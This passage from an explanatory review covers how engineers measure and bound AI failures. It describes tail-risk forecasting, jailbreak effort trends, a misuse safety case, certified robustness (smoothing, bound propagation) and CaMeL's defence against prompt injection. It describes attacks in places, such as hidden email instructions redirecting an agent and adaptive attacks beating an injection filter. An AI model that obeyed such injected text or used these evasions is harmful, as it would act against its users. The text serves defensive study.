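| 100 | 1 in 100,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
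| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

To make a forecast, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into the score −log(−log p). They plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare each is, fit a straight line, and extend it to the size of the deployment. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, predicts such a line under fairly general conditions.

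They tested this on generated prompts that asked Claude models about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72 per cent were. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time.

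The method assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same source, and Jones and colleagues limit their misuse tests to adversaries that don't adapt. The method can fail even when the source stays the same. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, consider a dangerous prompt that occurs once in 100 million prompts. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion would contain about 100. If the scores of common prompts carry little information about such rare ones, no forecast from the test can be reliable. For all eleven models they tried on real user prompts marked as toxic, the method underestimated the highest chance of a reply that began with an offensive word.

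Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make the forecast accurate. They repeatedly split the training prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecast the second from the first, and penalise the model for the error. They allow only updates that would lower a prompt's risk score, so the model can't improve the forecast by becoming more dangerous. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. The large training sets contained the rare kinds of input, so the result is weaker evidence about kinds that no training set contains.

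Other methods reduce the work needed to measure rare failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples replies from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, then corrects for how much more often that version gives harmful replies. With 500 samples, it can estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 for a given prompt. Ordinary sampling would need about 10,000 replies, on average, to produce a harmful one. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often prompts make a model use extreme amounts of computing resources. Its figures apply to a stated reference distribution of prompts, which an attacker needn't follow.

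### How much effort does an attack take?

The effort adaptive attackers need may be more predictable. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured attack success on models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, mostly in classification tasks such as recognising spam. Their attacks added text to the input, and the success rate rose smoothly with the computation spent on the attack, whether or not the model had adversarial training. On several tasks, five rounds of this training cut the success rate from above 90 per cent to below 20 per cent.

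They then calculated how much computation an attacker needs to keep a 2 per cent success rate on the spam task as the defender trains for longer. For every model size, doubling the defender's computation less than doubled what the attacker needed. If each doubling raised the attacker's requirement by 41 per cent, for example, a defender that used four times as much computation would force the attacker to use only twice as much. Larger models were harder to attack for a given amount of defensive training, and if that trend continues, defenders could eventually gain the advantage.

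These curves show how much effort one kind of attack takes. Training against text added at the end of a prompt also protected larger models when the attacker inserted the text slightly earlier, but no model reliably resisted the same method when the text came at the beginning. Extrapolating the curves is also risky. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes earlier reports that the success of repeated jailbreak attempts follows a clean power law in the number of attempts.

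Human attackers' effort is naturally measured in working time. In December 2025 the British government reported in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase. Every system they tested was still vulnerable. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, gives figures of ten minutes and seven hours for models released about six months apart. The time needed also varied by subject, from ten minutes for some harmful content to five hours for biological misuse.

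### Fewer flaws or a tired attacker?

How quickly an attacker finds new flaws depends on how many remain and how skilled the attacker is. In the Go experiment, three of the later attackers did poorly against defenders that used a lot of search, but the ninth attacker then beat them.

An attacker may also fall behind as defenders improve. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models and found that success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Davies found only a weak link between a model's general capability and its resistance to the institute's testers, which suggests that much of the drop reflects the limits of the attacking models.

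Engineers can check the attacker by running it, with the same budget, against an old defender whose flaws they already know. If it no longer finds those flaws, its falling success against the new defender is poor evidence of safety. If it still finds them, engineers can test the new defender with a larger budget and with fresh attackers that use different methods. A discovery rate that stays low in these tests is better evidence that few flaws remain that those methods can find.

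The overlap between two independent teams' findings can also be used to estimate how many kinds of attack exist. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas note that software engineers borrowed this technique from ecologists, who estimate animal populations by catching, marking and recapturing animals. Suppose each team finds 20 kinds of attack. If 16 are the same, the estimated total is 20 × 20/16 = 25, and the teams have found 24 of them. If only two are the same, the estimated total is 200, and they have found 38. The estimate assumes that all kinds are equally easy to find. Teams that share tools or training tend to miss the same kinds, which makes the estimate too low.

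### A price and a period of validity

If engineers can measure attackers' effort reliably, they can say roughly how much effort a new break should take and how soon the developer will patch it. This assurance is weaker than a worst-case bound, but it doesn't require the training loop to converge. The effort estimate has to reflect the easiest attack that works, including old ones. If retraining brings back an old weakness, attackers can reuse a published attack with almost no effort, so engineers need to test each update against the whole archive of known attacks.

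The number of attackers matters as much as the work needed to find each break. If a break takes 1,000 hours of work on average and 50 people each search for 20 hours a week, they will find about one a week. If the developer notices each break immediately and patches it in a day, attackers will have a working break about one-eighth of the time. With 500 people searching, they will have a working break more than half the time.

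Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, build a full argument of this kind for a hypothetical AI assistant. It concerns novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer proceeds as follows:

1. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests.
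2. A red team tries to get the assistant to fulfil them, and the developer records how many requests each member gets through and how long it takes. It adds time for the accounts that real users would lose to bans.
3. The developer combines these times with experts' estimates of how long novices would persist and how likely they would be to succeed, and calculates the expected harm.

For example, suppose a harmful project needs 300 answers and a novice can use ten a day. The project takes 30 days without safeguards, or 90 if evading them adds 60 days. If half of novices would persist for 30 days but only 5 per cent for 90, the safeguards cut the number who finish by 90 per cent.

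The argument also tries to rule out the possibility that the attackers have tired. The developer hires skilled red-teamers, pays them well for successful attacks and gives them no shares in the company. It trains on their attacks only through routine patching, to keep the safeguards from becoming specialised against that team.

The red team keeps working after release. If the risk is forecast to exceed the agreed limit, the developer must improve the safeguards or restrict access within a month. To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made all the safeguards useless. The risk took three months to pass the limit, because harmful projects take time. Both figures are illustrative, since the month is an arbitrary choice and the three months depend on the simulation's settings.

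The seven hours Davies reports is short compared with a project lasting months. Novices would probably need longer than the institute's experts, but they could use a jailbreak someone else had published. For a system with that level of protection, the argument would therefore depend mainly on how quickly the developer detects and patches each break.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates would be highly uncertain in practice, and that the argument is hard to make when a few requests can do serious harm. If an attacker can cause that harm in a few days, a one-month response is too slow. The developer must also be able to change the safeguards or withdraw access, which it can't do once it has published the model's weights.

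## Which guarantees hold however the model was trained?

Finding an easier attack can invalidate an estimate of how much effort an attack takes, but not a certificate, which covers every attack in the attack set. A certificate is a proof about one frozen model, so it holds whether the training loop converged, cycled or stopped early. If engineers retrain the model, they need a new certificate.

### Randomised smoothing

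*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) shows how to turn any ordinary image classifier into a certifiable one. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, runs the original classifier on them and gives the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

The attack set limits the total size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes to all the colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker with a limit of 1 could change one colour value by its full range of 255 steps, or 1,000 colour values by 8 steps each.

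Let p_A be the probability that the original classifier gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability that it gives the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's answer stays the same for every change smaller than

> R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of the bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. If σ is 0.5 and the original classifier labels 90 per cent of noisy copies "cat" and the rest "dog", the radius R is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

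The proof uses the least favourable classifier that fits these probabilities. That classifier separates "cat" from "dog" with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change, 1.28 standard deviations from the picture, a distance of 0.64. Moving the picture by 0.64 puts it on the boundary and ties the vote. With any smaller change, "cat" still wins. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from the two probabilities alone.

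The theorem holds for any original classifier, however it was trained, but training affects the size of the radius. A classifier that has never seen noisy pictures will often get them wrong, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs with noise. Newer systems, including the one in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), first clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise.

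Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so testers estimate it from a sample and use a cautious lower limit. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per picture and accepted a 0.1 per cent chance of issuing a false certificate. If the network labels 90,000 of those copies "cat", the lower limit on p_A is about 0.897 and the certified radius falls only from 0.64 to 0.63. With 90 out of 100 copies, the limit is about 0.775 and the radius is 0.38. Larger samples have diminishing returns. Even if every copy gets the same label, the largest radius that can be certified is 1.5σ with 100 copies and 3.8σ with 100,000. Certifying one photograph from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, took 110 seconds.

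This sampling error is less troublesome than the error in a random test of attacks, because the tester draws the noise and the attacker can't influence it. But the deployed classifier also has to sample, and it abstains when the vote is too close. It abstained on 12 per cent of ImageNet pictures with 100 copies per picture, and on 1 per cent with 10,000. An attacker within the certified radius can't change the winning answer, but might narrow its lead enough to make the classifier abstain much more often.

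The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier. If engineers deploy the original one by itself to save time, they have no guarantee.

### Carrying an interval through a network

Bound propagation needs no sampling. Its simplest version, interval bound propagation (IBP), starts with the range of values the attacker can give each input and calculates a range for every neuron, one layer at a time. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) gives the rule for a layer, which is to multiply the centre of the range by the weights and its width by the absolute values of the weights.

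The following network is small enough to check by hand. It has one input, x, and two neurons, and it classifies x as "cat" if the output is positive.

> h₁ = max(0, x + 2)
>
> h₂ = max(0, x + 1)
>
> output = h₁ − h₂

Suppose the unaltered input is 0. The lowest output that IBP allows for is the lowest h₁ minus the highest h₂.

| Largest change to x | Range of h₁ | Range of h₂ | IBP's range for the output | True output |
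|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.6 to 2.4 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.2 to 1.8 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 to 3 | 0 to 2 | −1 to 3 | 1 |

In the first row the whole range is positive, so no allowed change can alter the answer. In the second row the range includes negative numbers, so IBP can't certify the network. The network is still robust there, because its output is (x + 2) − (x + 1) = 1 for any x between −1 and 1. The bound of −1 combines h₁ at x = −1 with h₂ at x = 1, and no single input produces both values.

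A verifier can tighten the bound by splitting the problem into cases. If it cuts the range from −1 to 1 into four equal pieces, IBP gives a lower bound of 0.5 on each piece, which certifies the network. But the number of cases can grow exponentially with the size of the network, and computing the exact answer is NP-hard.

### How much can researchers certify?

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, compared networks trained only adversarially with networks of the same design whose adversarial training also used IBP. The limits in the table apply to each colour value separately, on a scale from 0 to 255. TinyImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet.

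| Dataset and limit | Training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 | Adversarial only | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 | With IBP | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 | Adversarial only | 73.6% | 42.0% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 | With IBP | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 | Adversarial only | 46.8% | 33.2% | about 0% |
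| TinyImageNet, 1 | With IBP | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% |

Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no allowed change alters the answer. The figures of about 0 are rough because they come from ten pictures per network, none of which the verifier could certify within the 1,000-second limit. The networks with only adversarial training may still resist most attacks in the set, as the AutoAttack results suggest, but the verifier couldn't prove it.

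With the standard limit of 8 on CIFAR-10, the highest certified accuracy in Melis and colleagues' comparison is 40.4 per cent, from a specialised design called SortNet. RobustBench's leader is 73.7 per cent accurate under the best known attacks, but nobody can certify a network like it because the bounds are too loose. Loose bounds explain little of the low score in the table's fourth row, where certified accuracy is within a point of accuracy under attack. That network is less accurate than the leader because training it to have tight bounds lowered its accuracy on unaltered pictures by almost 20 points, and because it is a small seven-layer network that learned from far fewer pictures.

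Adversarial training alone produced networks that the verifier couldn't certify, but it helps when combined with IBP. An attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss and IBP gives an upper bound, so a training objective can mix the two. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 2, training on IBP alone gave a certified accuracy of 56.0 per cent. Melis and colleagues reached 65.1 per cent by having the new network imitate an adversarially trained one, but an earlier method that mixed in adversarial training had already reached 64.4 per cent, so most of the gain came from the mixing. With a limit of 8, the total improvement over IBP alone was only 0.6 points.

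On TinyImageNet, reducing the weight on IBP in the mixture raised certified accuracy up to a point, then lowered it sharply. The certificates are valid even if the adversarial training didn't converge, because the verifier checks only the finished network.

Engineers can also certify a network by building it so that its output can't change faster than its input. If a two-class network's score can never change by more than the size of the change to the picture, a score of 0.3 certifies a radius of 0.3. But the limits on how much each layer can enlarge a change multiply across layers. If ten layers could each double a change, the bound would be 1,024 times as large and the certified radius would shrink to about 0.0003. The networks in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoid this by using layers that preserve or reduce distances.

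The best LipNeXt network for CIFAR-10 has a certified accuracy of 55.8 per cent for changes of total size up to 0.42. Bunzel lists another network with 87.3 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, even with larger changes of up to 0.5. That network's true accuracy under attack may be lower, because it uses the MeanSparse filter, whose apparent benefit vanished under better attacks in other tests.

On ImageNet, LipNeXt's two-billion-parameter network certifies 22.4 per cent of pictures at a radius of 1, up from 14.2 per cent for an earlier network of the same general kind. Smoothing certifies more pictures at large radii. Cohen and colleagues used it to certify 37 per cent at a radius of 1 in 2019, and *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 32.7 per cent at a radius of 1.5. However, smoothing requires many runs per picture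 and has a small chance of error.

### Limiting what a fooled model can do

A proof about small changes to a language model's input would leave out most attacks. Engineers can instead assume that the attacker will fool the model, and restrict what the rest of the system lets the model do. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, propose that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can meet this standard, so their designs restrict the tasks an agent can perform.

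CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies this principle to prompt injection. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

1. A privileged model, which sees only the user's request, writes a short program. The program fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
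2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. To extract the address, it calls a second, quarantined model that reads the email but can't use any tools.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. The address came from an email, so it counts as untrusted.
4. Before each action, the interpreter checks a policy. In this case it may send the reminder to a known address, but must ask the user about an unknown one.

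If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward all the user's files, the files aren't forwarded, because the program has no such step. A hidden instruction could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Willison's earlier design had the two models but not the labels, so it would have sent the reminder to the attacker, whereas CaMeL asks the user before sending it.

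The argument assumes the attacker fully controls the quarantined model, so the guarantee depends on the interpreter and the policies, not on how robust training made the model. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) listed machine-checked proofs about the design as future work. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) has since modelled the design in a small formal language and proved a noninterference theorem, which limits how untrusted data can affect trusted results. A bug in the real interpreter could still break the guarantee.

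### What CaMeL costs

The usual test is AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals in simulated office, messaging, banking and travel software, according to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when nobody was attacking. The paper's own competing system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59.

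The SecureClaw team had to adapt CaMeL's code to run the comparison, which may have put it at a disadvantage. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports more favourable results, with CaMeL stopping nearly all the attacks and keeping task performance comparable. But *Can CaMeLs Talk?* also found a substantial loss in task performance when individual agents used CaMeL in a version of AgentDojo where several agents work together. CaMeL therefore does seem to reduce task performance, though how much depends on the set-up.

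AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, so zero successes in 629 attempts would be weak evidence if the design didn't explain the result. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) built an attacker that adapts to the defence. PIGuard, a filter trained to recognise injections, blocked every fixed attack on a GPT-4o mini agent, but the adaptive attacks succeeded 28 per cent of the time. Five defences kept the success rate of fixed attacks on this agent near zero, but only one of them, Progent, which restricts the agent's actions, held up against the adaptive attacks.

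### What CaMeL leaves uncovered

CaMeL controls which actions the agent takes and where data goes, but several kinds of harm remain possible:

- An injection can change what a message contains. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. Text in the calendar can't change the recipient, but it can rewrite the schedule.
- CaMeL trusts the user's request, so it doesn't stop an injection that the user has pasted in by accident. For the same reason, it doesn't address jailbreaks.
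- The time a program takes to run may reveal private data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* suggests making the running time independent of confidential inputs.
- Somebody has to write and maintain the policies. If they require approval too often, Willison warns, users may start approving everything.

CaMeL also checks each action separately, so it can't easily enforce a rule about a whole task. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security team that requires every incident ticket to be resolved or passed on before the agent finishes. Its extension of CaMeL converts the agent's program into a diagram of all the paths it could take, then checks the rule on every path before the program runs. If a path breaks the rule, the privileged model receives that path and tries to repair the program. The diagram lets loops repeat any number of times, even if the real program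 never could, so the checker may reject a safe program, much as IBP can fail to certify a robust network.

### Defining the attack and the failure

Every certificate needs a precise attack set and a precise definition of failure. For image classifiers, both are easy to write down but only roughly match what people want. An attack set can leave out changes such as rotations, and it can also include pictures whose correct answer has changed, for example if its radius is big enough to turn a handwritten 3 into an 8.

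Failure usually means the classifier's answer changes. Researchers know the correct answers for test pictures and count only correct answers towards certified accuracy. For a new picture, the certificate guarantees only that small changes won't alter the classifier's answer, which may already be wrong.

For language models, the attack set can be described simply as "any text from an outsider", and CaMeL can use that description because its guarantee doesn't depend on what the text contains. Failure is harder to define. Software can check whether an agent sent money to an unknown account, but it has no such test for whether a summary is misleading or whether an explanation of chemistry would help someone build a weapon. A certificate could rely on a reward model to identify failures, as the Self-RedTeam theorem does, but it would inherit that model's mistakes.

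Often even the user hasn't specified what the agent should do, and Ma and colleagues note that people typically leave at least some details to the agent. They divide requests into those that specify the action and all its details, those that leave some details to be found in a document, and those that tell the agent to do whatever the document asks. Attacks succeeded far more often on the last kind. If a user tells an agent to handle whatever is in an email, the agent can learn what the user wants only from the email, which an attacker may have written.

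An agent that does nothing satisfies any rule that only forbids actions, as does a defender that refuses every request. CaMeLoT can therefore also require certain actions, and it can use a language model to extract these requirements from the user's request. Software then rejects any requirement that is malformed or refers to a tool that doesn't exist. But a well-formed requirement that misstates what the user wanted would pass this check, and the verifier could then correctly prove that the agent meets the wrong requirement.
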